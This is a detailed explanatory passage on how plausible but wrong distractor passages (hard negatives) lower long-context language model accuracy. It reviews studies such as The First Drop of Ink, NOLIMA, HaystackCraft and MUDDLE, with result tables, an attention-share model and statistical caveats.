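A tester can measure the effect of distraction by keeping the input length fixed and gradually replacing filler with hard negatives. Muhan Gao, Zih-Ching Chen and Kuan-Hao Huang did this in *The First Drop of Ink*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They found that a small share of hard negatives caused most of the drop in performance.

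Gao, Chen and Huang took questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which mostly ask for single facts, and from HotpotQA, which requires several. Each input contained, in random order, the gold passage and enough 100–150-token distractors to reach a length between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. "Easy" distractors were neutral padding that repeated a line about green grass and blue sky. "Random" ones were arbitrary Wikipedia passages. "Hard" ones were Wikipedia passages that BM25 had matched to the question, excluding any in which GPT-4o-mini found the answer. The researchers mixed hard passages with either easy or random ones, raised the hard share in steps from 0% to 100%, and tested 200 questions at each step.

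### How much of the loss comes early

The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions answered correctly at 128,000 tokens, with neutral padding making up the rest of the input.

| Model | No hard negatives | 1% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 100% | Drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 23.0 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0 | 85.5 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 66.0 | 62.0 | 0.58 |
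| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 69.0 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 41.0 | 32.5 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 84.5 | 82.0 | 77.5 | 0.50 |

The drop ratio is the part of the total loss that comes with the first tenth of hard negatives:

drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%)

If every hard negative did the same harm, the ratio would be 0.1. A ratio of 0.58 means that 58% of the loss came with the first tenth of the hard negatives. Gao, Chen and Huang report 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B, but their detailed scores give 0.63 for that model and 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B. The discrepancy matters little because, with 200 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to seven points.

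The ratio is unreliable when the total loss is small. On HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.0% with only random filler, 43.5% when hard negatives replaced a tenth of it and 48.0% when they replaced all of it, which gives a meaningless ratio of 5.5. Qwen2.5-7B's published score of 91.0% on PopQA with only random passages also looks like a mistake, because the model scored only 74.5% with half as much random text. This score makes accuracy appear to fall to 41.0% when hard negatives replace 1% of the passages.

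The same results show what each kind of distractor does at equal length, here 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Natural Questions: neutral | Random | Hard | HotpotQA: neutral | Random | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0 | 82.5 | 62.0 | 70.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 | 68.5 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 91.5 | 77.5 | 90.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |

On Natural Questions, random passages reduced the performance of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next-80B little or not at all, and hard negatives caused most or all of the drop. On HotpotQA, random passages did nearly as much harm as hard negatives. One possible reason is that a repeated filler line makes gold text stand out, which helps most when a model has to find several facts.

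Length alone lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on Natural Questions only slightly. With neutral padding, the score fell from 89.0% at 4,000 tokens to 87.0% at 128,000. Du and colleagues found far larger drops on most of their reasoning tasks.

### Number or share

A tenth of the distractors is about three passages in a 4,000-token input and about a hundred in a 128,000-token input. Replacing a tenth of them with hard negatives therefore has much less effect in short inputs. At 4,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.0% on Natural Questions with no hard negatives, 89.5% when a tenth of the distractors were hard negatives, and 82.5% when all of them were.

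The pattern is simpler among inputs with about the same number of hard negatives. Every row below has 10 to 13 of them, and neutral padding fills the rest of the input.

| Input length | Hard share | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40% | 85.0 | 75.0 | 91.0 |
| 8,000 | 20% | 88.0 | 71.0 | 90.5 |
| 16,000 | 10% | 88.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| 32,000 | 5% | 85.0 | 72.0 | 89.5 |
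| 64,000 | 2% | 86.5 | 71.5 | 87.0 |
| 128,000 | 1% | 85.5 | 69.0 | 88.0 |

With about a hundred hard negatives in inputs of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.5–78.0% and Qwen3-Next-80B scored 83.5–86.5%, even though the share of hard negatives varied fortyfold. Qwen2.5-7B's scores varied more, from 45.5% to 62.0%. On these questions, the number of hard negatives therefore predicts accuracy better than their share does.

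Filling 128,000 tokens takes about a thousand matching passages per question, and the thousandth-best match is presumably less misleading than the tenth. If inputs with a small share of misleading passages contained mainly the best matches, this alone would make the first part of the curve steeper.

### How attention could produce the curve

Gao, Chen and Huang attribute the steep start to how a model divides its attention. The model computes a list of numbers called the query from the latest token, and two more lists, a key and a value, from each token it can attend to. To score a token, it multiplies each number in the query by the corresponding number in that token's key, adds up the products and divides the sum by a constant. A higher score means the key matches the query more closely.

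The softmax function, defined in the discussion of masking, turns these scores into shares, and the model adds up the values, weighted by those shares. Because softmax is exponential, a token that scores one point higher than another gets e (about 2.7) times its share, and a token that scores seven points higher gets about 1,100 times its share.

Suppose that the gold passage has G tokens, the distractors have D tokens, and the question and instructions have Q tokens. A share p of the distractor tokens belongs to hard negatives, and the rest to weaker distractors (easy or random ones). Every gold token scores s. Tokens in hard negatives score h points less, those in weaker distractors w points less, and those in the question and instructions q points less. The total weights are then:

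gold passage: G × e^s

hard negatives: p × D × e^(s − h)

weaker distractors: (1 − p) × D × e^(s − w)

question and instructions: Q × e^(s − q)

The gold passage's share of attention is its weight divided by the sum of all four. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by the gold weight gives:

gold share = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

where a = (D/G) × e^(−w), b = (D/G) × e^(−h) and c = (Q/G) × e^(−q).

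Hard negatives score closer to the gold passage than weaker distractors do, so b is larger than a. Each time a hard negative replaces a weaker distractor, the denominator grows by the same amount. That increase can cut the gold share by a large fraction when the denominator is small, but it makes little difference once the denominator is large.

For example, treat each passage as a single item, and let the gold passage score 9, each hard negative 8 and each easy distractor 1. With 100 distractors and no other text, the gold share changes as follows:

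| Hard negatives among the 100 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold share | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The weights are about 8,103 for the gold passage, 2,981 for a hard negative and 2.7 for an easy distractor. With ten hard negatives and ninety easy distractors, the gold passage's share of the total weight is 8,103 / (8,103 + 10 × 2,981 + 90 × 2.7), or 0.21. Replacing the first ten easy distractors with hard negatives reduces this share by 0.76, and replacing the other ninety reduces it by only another 0.19.

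### Checking the formula against measurements

The published formula leaves out the division by G, the length of the gold passage, so its a, b and c are too large by a factor of G. This doesn't affect the ratio b/a, which is still e^(w − h). Gao, Chen and Huang argue that this ratio alone determines the shape of the curve when a and b are much larger than 1, but a can be well below 1 once the division is restored.

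The margins were measured in Llama 3.1 8B, using the small fraction of attention heads (attention calculations that run in parallel) that concentrate on the relevant passage. Easy filler scored about 7–10 points below the gold passage, and hard negatives about 2–3 points below. The average difference between the two margins was 5.83, so a hard-negative token had about 340 times the weight of an easy one. The difference was 8.0 when 1% of the distractors were hard and 4.1 when 90% were, which would make the start of the curve even steeper.

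With margins of 8.5 and 2.5, 128,000 distractor tokens and a gold passage of 125 tokens, a is about 0.2 and b is about 84. If c is left out, the gold share is 83% with no hard negatives, 10% when they make up a tenth of the distractors and 1% when they make up all of them. With the published constants, it would be below 4% even with no hard negatives. After the correction, the gold share still drops steeply at first, but b/a alone no longer determines the shape of the curve.

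This calculated attention share drops by almost 99%, but Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions fell only from 87.0% to 62.0%. A little attention on the evidence may be enough, or the model may have learned some of the answers in training.

Other studies also suggest caution in treating attention as a stand-in for accuracy. *Keep Images in Sight* (2026) tested models that read images and found that adding 32,000 tokens of text before the question cut one Qwen model's attention to the image from 5.74% to 1.38%. Accuracy changed unevenly across models, and the paper warns against treating attention as a direct measure of understanding. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, D'Angelo et al. (2026) found that distant commas, articles and line breaks held about a sixth of a model's attention, excluding the tokens that routinely absorb unneeded attention. These distant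 tokens carried nothing useful for the prediction. A small share of attention on the gold passage therefore does not always mean that a competing passage drew more.

Gao, Chen and Huang tried to reduce the attention that hard negatives take by lowering the softmax temperature. They divided every score by 0.9, which exaggerates the differences between scores. In the worked example with ten hard negatives, this would raise the gold share only from 0.21 to 0.23. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced accuracy at every share of hard negatives, probably because the model had learned to work with the original scores.

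### Filtering passages out

People usually deal with hard negatives by filtering them out, which also shortens the input. To separate the two effects, Gao, Chen and Huang cut inputs from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens, removing only hard negatives from inputs that were mostly hard negatives, and only random passages from inputs that were mostly random passages.

| Input length | Hard share when removing hard negatives | Hard share when removing random passages |
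|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 89,000 | 71% | 29% |
| 47,000 | 44% | 56% |
| 27,000 | 3% | 97% |

For both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods improved accuracy by almost the same amount until the input was down to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard negatives did better only in the last step, when almost none of them remained. In another test, the researchers removed both kinds of passage in proportion, keeping the share of hard negatives at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy again rose as the input became shorter, and the share of hard negatives made little difference. The researchers conclude that ordinary filtering helps mainly by shortening the input.

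The attention formula does not predict this result. With the margins used above, cutting the hard negatives from about 102,000 tokens to 21,000 should raise the gold share from 1.5% to 7%. Removing random passages should leave it at about 5% if they attract as little attention as the easy filler. Either random passages attract more attention than that, or length affects accuracy in a way the formula leaves out.

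The effect of length itself may differ by model. On Natural Questions, with about 200 hard negatives and neutral padding, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.0% at 64,000 tokens and 34.0% at 128,000, so length itself had a large effect. Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.5% and 70.5%. When random passages replaced the neutral padding, Llama scored 72.5% at 64,000 tokens and 64.0% at 128,000, so some of its gain from filtering may have come from removing random distractors rather than from shortening the input.

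Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same 100 HotpotQA questions in inputs of 4,000 to 512,000 tokens (*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*). Each input contained the two paragraphs needed to answer the question, the eight similar distractors that HotpotQA supplies, and unrelated paragraphs as filler. Exact-match accuracy was 66% at 4,000 tokens, 65% at 32,000 and 57% at 512,000.

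At the longest length, keeping only the 16 paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest gave an accuracy of just 59%, because the filter dropped gold paragraphs for 21% of the questions. Where it kept both gold paragraphs, accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 59.5% for the same questions with the full input. Keeping 192 paragraphs raised overall accuracy to 64%, seven points above the full input, though the confidence interval for this gain extended down to zero. As the inputs grew, the eight similar distractors fell from more than a quarter of the paragraphs to about 0.2%, but accuracy on the full input did not rise. This fits the idea that reducing the share of distractors helps little when their number stays the same, although the added length may have hidden some benefit.

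### Decoys with a different answer

Ghaffari and colleagues also varied the number of misleading sentences at a fixed input size. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had to find a secret code in one sentence among 50 others. Some of the others were decoys that copied the evidence sentence but gave a different code. Each accuracy figure comes from 15 trials, and the last row shows the accuracy expected from choosing among the codes at random.

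| Decoys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 100 | 67 | 33 | 40 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Random choice (%) | 100 | 50 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Accuracy falls steeply at first, but so does the accuracy expected from random choice. As in Liu's secret-code task, contradiction between passages explains the drop, so we can't infer much from it about passages that are only on the same topic. In Liu's task, accuracy stayed at 100% even with 100 other sentences in the same format when they used a different label, such as "backup code".

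Ghaffari and colleagues also offer a theory of why more rivals do more harm. It treats the distractors' attention scores as independent random draws. If each distractor has a probability r of staying below the level at which it would take too much attention from the evidence, all N of them stay below it with probability r^N. Accuracy then has an upper limit:

accuracy ≤ base rate + (1 − base rate) × r^N

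The base rate is the accuracy the model could reach without using the evidence. If the base rate is zero and r is 0.99, the limit is 90% with 10 distractors and 37% with 100. The theory assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, but measurements on Gemma 3 4B contradicted this. The model also found the code every time among up to 400 unrelated sentences, so N has to be the number of serious rivals, not the number of passages.

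In *Unable to Forget* (2025), too, accuracy fell most steeply at the start. It fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of times the text updated each item, so going from one update to two lowered accuracy as much as going from 50 to 100. Each update also made the input longer.

### Biographies without contradictions

*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* avoids contradictory answers by using invented biographies. Each gives facts about one person, such as a birthplace and a hobby, and the question names the person. At a fixed input length, Yijun Yang, Zeyu Huang and colleagues made the other biographies more likely to include the kind of fact the question asked for. As these distractors became denser, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-1M, a version built for long inputs, fell more when the model had to calculate an age difference than when it had to look up a fact.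 They published the results as a heat map without numbers, so this is good evidence that density affects accuracy, but not that the first tenth causes most of the drop.

They also replaced the other biographies with Paul Graham's essays, and the same model did better. For a simple lookup, its score was 7.9% lower on the biographies than on the essays. The difference grew to 28.3% and 88.9% when it had to find more facts at once. A test that puts its evidence in unrelated essays can therefore seem almost as hard as a realistic one on simple questions but be far too easy on harder ones.

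### What the curve means for benchmarks

If the first hard negatives do the most harm, a benchmark that contains none measures accuracy at the steepest point of the curve. Its scores would then be much too high for real inputs that contain even a few. The data support this only for some models and question sets. In inputs of 128,000 tokens with neutral padding, about ten hard negatives lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 16.5–18 points on TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA, but lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's by only 1–5.5 points across the four question sets. On HotpotQA with random filler, Qwen3-Next-80B's curve has no steep start. The model scored 69.0% with no hard negatives, 67.0% when they made up a tenth of the filler and 69.5% when they made up all of it.

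The possible loss is also smaller in short inputs. At 4,000 tokens, or about 30 passages, replacing all the neutral padding with hard negatives lowered the three larger models' scores on Natural Questions by 5–10.5 points. At 128,000 tokens, it lowered them by 14–35.5 points. A clean score is therefore a better guide to how a system will perform when it reads a few dozen search results than when it reads hundreds.

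Hard negatives can also erase one model's lead over another. On PopQA at 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B led the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B by 24.5 points with neutral padding and trailed it by 3.5 with hard negatives alone. *A Controllable Examination* offers indirect evidence that this matters for real tasks. Across 12 models, scores on the biography test correlated at 0.853 with scores on HELMET, a set of realistic long-context tasks, compared with 0.559 for RULER, which uses artificial tasks. But the two artificial tests differ in more than their filler, and 12 models is a small sample.

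Most of the evidence for a steep first drop comes from small open models, and the largest model in *The First Drop of Ink* usually lost the least. Commercial models from 2025 and 2026 may lose even less. In *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini answered 76.3% of 270 questions correctly from the source document alone, 73.7% with two hard negatives added and 70.7% with four. Although each hard negative was a whole document of 10 to 40 pages, the first two lowered accuracy no more than the next two.

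## Plausible wrong documents compared with random ones

The best-known long-context test, needle in a haystack, contains no hard negatives (plausible wrong documents). The tester hides one fact in a long, unrelated text and asks the model for it. Greg Kamradt published the usual version in 2023, using Paul Graham's essays as the text. Many models score close to 100% on it.

The needle is easy to find because little else in the input resembles the question. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) calculated in *NOLIMA* that about 90% of the question's words also appear in the needle. The needle's subject can also make it easier to find. For *Context Rot*, Hong and colleagues hid facts about writing advice and about search technology in Graham's essays, which often discuss writing. Models found the facts about search technology more easily, but the needle's subject made very little difference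 when the haystack was a set of research papers.

Hong and colleagues found that all 18 of the models they tested did better at finding a needle when the sentences of the haystack were in random order than when they formed a coherent essay. This is surprising because a needle interrupts the argument of an essay, which might be expected to make it stand out more. Nobody has a good explanation for the result.

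### Questions that share few words with the evidence

The artificial benchmark RULER extends the needle test by hiding several facts at once, or by having a model track a variable or count words. But it pads these tasks with Graham's essays or repeated lines such as "The sky is blue", as Sileo (2025) notes in *Logic Haystacks*.

Modarressi and colleagues kept the unrelated filler and changed the wording of the question. In one example, the needle is a sentence stating that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering it requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version replaces Dresden with Saxony, the state that contains it. The filler consists of short excerpts from ten books, excluding any sentences worded too much like the questions.

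GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short inputs and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Ten of the 12 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, fell to half their short-input score or less. The short-input score is slightly inflated because it uses each question's best result from three input lengths. The table shows how much the wording changed Llama 3.3 70B's percentage of correct answers.

| Question | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 |
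|---|---|---|---|
| Names the landmark in the needle | 98.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Needs one step of background knowledge (Dresden) | 84.1 | 73.2 | 56.2 |
| Needs two steps (Saxony) | 57.4 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
| Needs two steps, but offers four names to choose from | 96.3 | 94.6 | 87.2 |

In the last row, the choices are the right name and three others from the filler. Guessing would score only 25%, so the names must have helped the model find the needle. A model can therefore show almost no loss or a very large one with the same kind of filler at the same length, depending on whether the question includes a word to look for.

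The results also show that a model can do well on RULER and still fail this test at much shorter lengths. Llama 3.1 70B passed RULER at lengths up to 32,000 tokens but this test only up to 2,000, even though the pass mark was lower on this test (80.3%, compared with 85.6% on RULER).

Modarressi and colleagues then added a sentence that contained the keyword from the question but was irrelevant to the answer. The longest input at which GPT-4o kept at least 85% of its short-input score fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000.

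### Distractors written to resemble the evidence

Sileo made the filler look like the evidence. Each input is a numbered list of simple statements, such as "Everyone who is happy is rich" and "Mary is happy". The model must name the lines that together contradict a claim, in this case that Mary is not rich. The filler lines come from the same set of grammatical rules and reuse many of the same names and properties. For comparison, Sileo also replaced the filler with the same number of sentences from Graham's essays.

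The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama 3, all of which scored nearly 100% on ordinary needle tests of at least 32,000 tokens. When the contradiction depended on two lines out of 1,024, none scored above 20%, although the input was only about 12,500 tokens long. Even when the contradiction depended on a single line, they did much worse when that line was surrounded by similar statements than when it was surrounded by essay sentences. Length is unlikely to explain this, since a generated line averages about 12 tokens and an essay sentence is probably longer.

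When the padding consisted of similar statements, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better than the other models on the single-line problems. Essay padding would have hidden most of this advantage. Still, a list of unconnected statements about invented people is not much like a real document either.

Hong and colleagues used more natural sentences. In their needle, the best writing tip from a college classmate was to write every week. Each of their four distractors changes one detail: the tip comes from a professor, it is the worst advice rather than the best, the classmate is from high school, or the speaker no longer believes in it. They tested each model with none, one or all four distractors, at eight input lengths.

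One distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the harm grew as the input became longer. Each distractor is a single sentence that adds almost nothing to the length, so the drop in performance at any given length comes from distraction. Some distractors did more harm than others. In one set of tests, the sentence about high school did the most, and that sentence and the "worst advice" sentence appeared most often in wrong answers. GPT models tended to give a confident wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 more often replied that they could not find the answer.

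This is good evidence that a near miss can mislead a model, but weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. Each haystack had only one needle with distractors, and the researchers wrote the distractors themselves. They published the scores as charts rather than tables, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with other studies. Chroma also has a commercial interest in retrieval software.

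### Distractors chosen by real retrievers

Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Haystack Engineering*, took their distractors from retrievers instead. Their test, HaystackCraft, has 500 questions, 80% of which require facts from two to four Wikipedia articles. Every input includes the gold articles. The rest of the input consists of the other articles that a retriever ranks highest for the question, out of almost seven million. The table gives F1 scores with the gold articles alone and with 128,000 tokens of text.

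| Model | Gold articles only | BM25 | Embedding retriever | Both combined | Both combined, then reranked by links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8 | 37.2 | 31.5 | 30.2 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.7 | 30.7 | 25.9 | 25.1 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 55.6 | 39.5 | 36.1 | 35.2 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 61.8 | 45.9 | 42.4 | 42.9 | 49.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.5 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
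| Gemma 3 27B | 67.7 | 51.7 | 49.0 | 48.4 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.2 | 60.6 | 60.1 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.7 | 60.1 | 59.2 | 57.3 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.9 | 62.4 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.3 | 64.9 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 71.6 | 66.1 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 |
| o4-mini | 76.0 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 70.1 |

The oracle gap with BM25 ranges from about 5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37 for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.1 70B also went from leading Qwen2.5-7B-1M by 12 points on the gold articles to trailing it by 9.

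All 12 models did worse with the embedding retriever's distractors than with BM25's. Li and colleagues also report, in a shorter version with ten models, that articles with a similar meaning are harder to ignore than articles with similar words. But the average difference between the retrievers was only 2.5 points, while the average gap for the embedding retriever was about 18 points. The rest of that gap could come from length or from distraction that both retrievers cause. The test can't separate these because it has no version with random articles or neutral padding.

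The last column shows scores after reranking, which moves Wikipedia articles up if they are closely linked to the ones the retriever ranked highest. For Llama 3.1 70B, this raised the score by 11 points, or 44%. Some of that gain came from the order of the articles rather than from better filler, because the articles appeared in ranked order and reranking could also move the gold ones. When Li and colleagues shuffled the articles, reranking raised the score only from 28.8 to 33.2. Shuffling did not remove the difference between BM25 and the embedding retriever, which averaged about three points.

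Stronger models' scores fell less. On a random sample of 100 of the questions, GPT-5 scored 78.3 with the gold articles and 71.7 with 128,000 tokens from the embedding retriever. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 75.9 to 68.5.

Models can also produce their own plausible errors. Li and colleagues asked them to read the articles, write a summary and a better question, and search again. Gemma 3 12B wrote that the theologian John Dury had died in Edinburgh, when he was born there. It put the mistake into its next query and never corrected it. After three rounds with 128,000 tokens of text, GPT-5 mini scored 37.9, compared with 70.1 when it answered straight away. But it scored 39.6 after three rounds with the gold articles alone, so the length and noise of the input can't explain most of the drop. GPT-5 mini sometimes rewrote an open question as a multiple-choice one and then answered "A".

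In *UNREAL*, Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026) compared retrieved passages with random ones, which HaystackCraft does not do. They used the *NOLIMA* questions, always kept the passage containing the answer, and added either retrieved passages or the same number of random ones. Retrieved passages lowered scores more, and the difference grew as more passages were added. Both kinds of passage averaged about 140 tokens, so length can't explain the difference. But these questions may exaggerate the difference, because a retriever can easily find passages that share more words with the question than the passage containing the answer does.

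### Hard negatives and random documents of matched length

Luo and colleagues made the same comparison with whole documents in MUDDLE. Its 270 questions are about 85 long documents, such as research papers, manuals and financial reports. Each question appears with its source document alone, with two or four hard negatives added, and with two or four random documents added. The inputs with four added documents are roughly 90,000–95,000 tokens long.

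The random documents are hard negatives from other questions, so both kinds of distractor come from the same searches and have the same range of lengths. They differ mainly in whether they match the subject of the question. A random document may still be on a related subject, which would make the measured difference too small. The table gives the percentage of answers that another language model judged correct.

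| Model | Source alone | Two hard negatives | Two random documents | Four hard negatives | Four random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Two random documents did not lower GPT-5 mini's score, and four lowered it by 1.5 points. Four hard negatives lowered it by 5.6 points, so about 4 of those points came from the similarity of the subject. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost little in any condition and did slightly better with four hard negatives than with four random documents. Grok 4.3 did slightly better with hard negatives than with random documents when there were two, but worse when there were four.

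These differences amount to a handful of questions. With hard negatives, GPT-5 mini answered eight fewer questions correctly than with random documents when there were two of them, and 11 fewer when there were four. Whether such a difference could be chance depends on how one compares the scores. If two separate groups of 270 questions had produced the two scores, the standard error of the difference would be:

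√((0.748 × 0.252 + 0.707 × 0.293) / 270) ≈ 3.8 points

A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant, so 4.1 points would not be enough. But the questions are the same in both conditions, and most of them probably have the same result in both. A paired comparison looks only at the questions whose result changes. Suppose that hard negatives turned 21 right answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones, for a net loss of 11. The standard error would then be roughly:

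√(21 + 10) / 270 ≈ 2.1 points

The same 4.1 points would now be about twice the standard error. Luo and colleagues made paired comparisons of this kind, pooled the results for two and four documents, and reported p = 0.016 for GPT-5 mini. If hard negatives and random documents were equally harmful, a difference at least as large as the one they found would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time.

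The evidence is probably weaker than this figure suggests. Pooling uses each question twice, and the two-document sets are part of the four-document sets. Questions about the same source also share hard negatives, so one unusually misleading document could affect up to 17 questions. The result depends on the scoring method too. By exact match, GPT-5 mini did slightly better with four hard negatives (44.8%) than with four random documents (43.7%), and its F1 scores were less than a point apart. The judge is better at telling whether a freely worded answer is right, but a robust effect would ideally show up in all three measures.

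The median input with two hard negatives was also 11% longer than the one with two random documents. This difference probably matters little, because adding two random documents more than doubled the length of the input without lowering GPT-5 mini's score.

The paired comparison between four hard negatives and the source alone gave p = 0.008 for GPT-5 mini and 0.026 for Grok 4.3. This is fairly good evidence of a small oracle gap in two of the three models. The evidence that similar subject matter causes the gap is weaker and comes mainly from one model.

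### When random documents seem to help

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) reported that adding random passages could improve accuracy by up to 35%. The study gave four small models questions from Google users, along with the gold passage, which contains the answer, and other 100-word passages from Wikipedia. On-topic passages without the answer lowered accuracy, as expected. For a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse, such a passage might describe the colour of Joséphine's horse. But models sometimes did better with the gold passage plus passages drawn at random from all of Wikipedia than with the gold passage alone.

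If this were a general effect, the oracle gap could be negative, and a clean test could underestimate a model. But the set-up was unusual. The researchers compressed the models to save memory, told them to answer in at most five tokens, and cut off every answer after 15. They also gave the instructions as plain text, without the formatting normally used for chat models.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiment. Under the original conditions, they found the same effect with Llama 2 and MPT, two of the models used in the first study. They then tested newer models, used the proper chat format, allowed answers of up to 100 tokens and removed the five-token instruction. Scores with the gold passage alone improved, and the benefit of random passages disappeared for several newer models and became much weaker for Llama 3 8B.

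Many of the original errors were answers that were badly formed or cut short by the 15-token limit. For example, a model that begins by restating the question may reach the limit before it gives the answer. If random passages make its replies shorter, its score will rise even though it reads no better. The apparent benefit of random passages therefore came largely from an oracle score that was too low. The repeat covers only small models, but MUDDLE also shows little sign of a benefit, as GPT-5 mini answered only one more question correctly with two random documents.

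Random passages also raised some scores in *More Documents, Same Length*, but only by replacing on-topic text, so the result does not show that adding random passages helps.

### Why the choice of distractor matters so much

To find the evidence, a model needs a feature that distinguishes it from the rest of the input. Among Graham's essays, words shared with the question are enough. When every distractor contains the same words, the model has to check details, such as whether the advice came from a college classmate or a high-school one. If a distractor shares more words with the question than the evidence does, word overlap favors the wrong passage. Similarly, in the attention calculation described earlier, a rival takes a large share only if its score is close to that of the evidence.

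A test with easy filler can therefore show no drop in accuracy for a model that would do much worse among hard negatives. The choice of filler matters less if the model checks details reliably, as Gemini 3.5 Flash seems to do in MUDDLE, or if most of its errors have another cause. GPT-5 mini got almost a quarter of the MUDDLE questions wrong with the source document alone, and distractors can lower its score little further on those questions.

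Testers can also make distractors too hard, as Hong and colleagues may have done with their four near misses. Testing with distractors from a system's own retriever gives a better estimate of how that system will perform.

### Checking that a hard negative lacks the answer

The more closely a distractor resembles the evidence, the more likely it is to contain an answer. If it contains the correct answer, it helps the model and makes the oracle gap look too small. If it supports a different but defensible answer, a model that gives that answer loses points, and the gap looks too large.

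Luo and colleagues rejected documents that shared too many words with the source and searched the rest for the reference answer. They also asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer each question from a candidate document's title and abstract, and dropped the document if the answer was right. After these automatic filters, people reviewed 274 items and sent 42 (about 15%) back for repair, for reasons that included leaked answers, duplicate distractors and questions answerable from general knowledge.

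These checks can still miss an answer deep in a document. Claude Haiku 4.5 read only the title and abstract, and the word search ignored short words and small numbers and could not detect paraphrases. HaystackCraft is more vulnerable to this problem because any article outside the labelled gold set can serve as a distractor, even if it contains the answer.

Modarressi and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B read all of the books' text in overlapping 1,000-character pieces and flag any piece that might suggest an answer to one of the questions. One of the researchers reviewed the flagged pieces and removed conflicting text, and they repeated the process until nothing was left to remove. To test the method, they planted each needle in 100 random pieces, and the model found the answer 99.8% of the time. The method works well for answers that fit in a short passage, but could miss one that depends on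 facts in separate pieces.

Sileo's artificial language makes it possible to prove that a problem has exactly one correct set of evidence lines. He used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical deductions, to find statements that contradicted each other, and removed enough of them to make the list consistent. He then took out each line of evidence in turn and kept only the problems in which the contradiction with the claim disappeared every time.

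No such proof is possible for ordinary documents, but a tester can extend Luo and colleagues' check, which used titles and abstracts, by giving a model the complete hard negatives without the source document. If the model answers more questions correctly than it does with no text, some of the hard negatives probably contain answers or strong hints.

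## NoisyBench: eleven existing tests with distractors added

Distractors can lower scores even when the question contains all the information a model needs and there is no passage to find. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the model must work out Jessica's age. The added sentence compares Jessica's age with that of Claire's father.

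When prompted to reason step by step, Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the altered ones. As with Jia and Liang's added sentences, distraction must explain nearly all of the drop. Sentences on the same topic as the problem did the most harm, lowering accuracy to 63.1%, but even unrelated ones, such as a sentence about a person's shoe size, lowered it to 80.7%.

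The 95.0% is an unusually high starting point. Shi and colleagues used 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. With the same prompt, Codex solved only about 60% of a broader set. Codex may have solved some of the 100 by luck, in which case any change of wording could have lowered its score by a few points.

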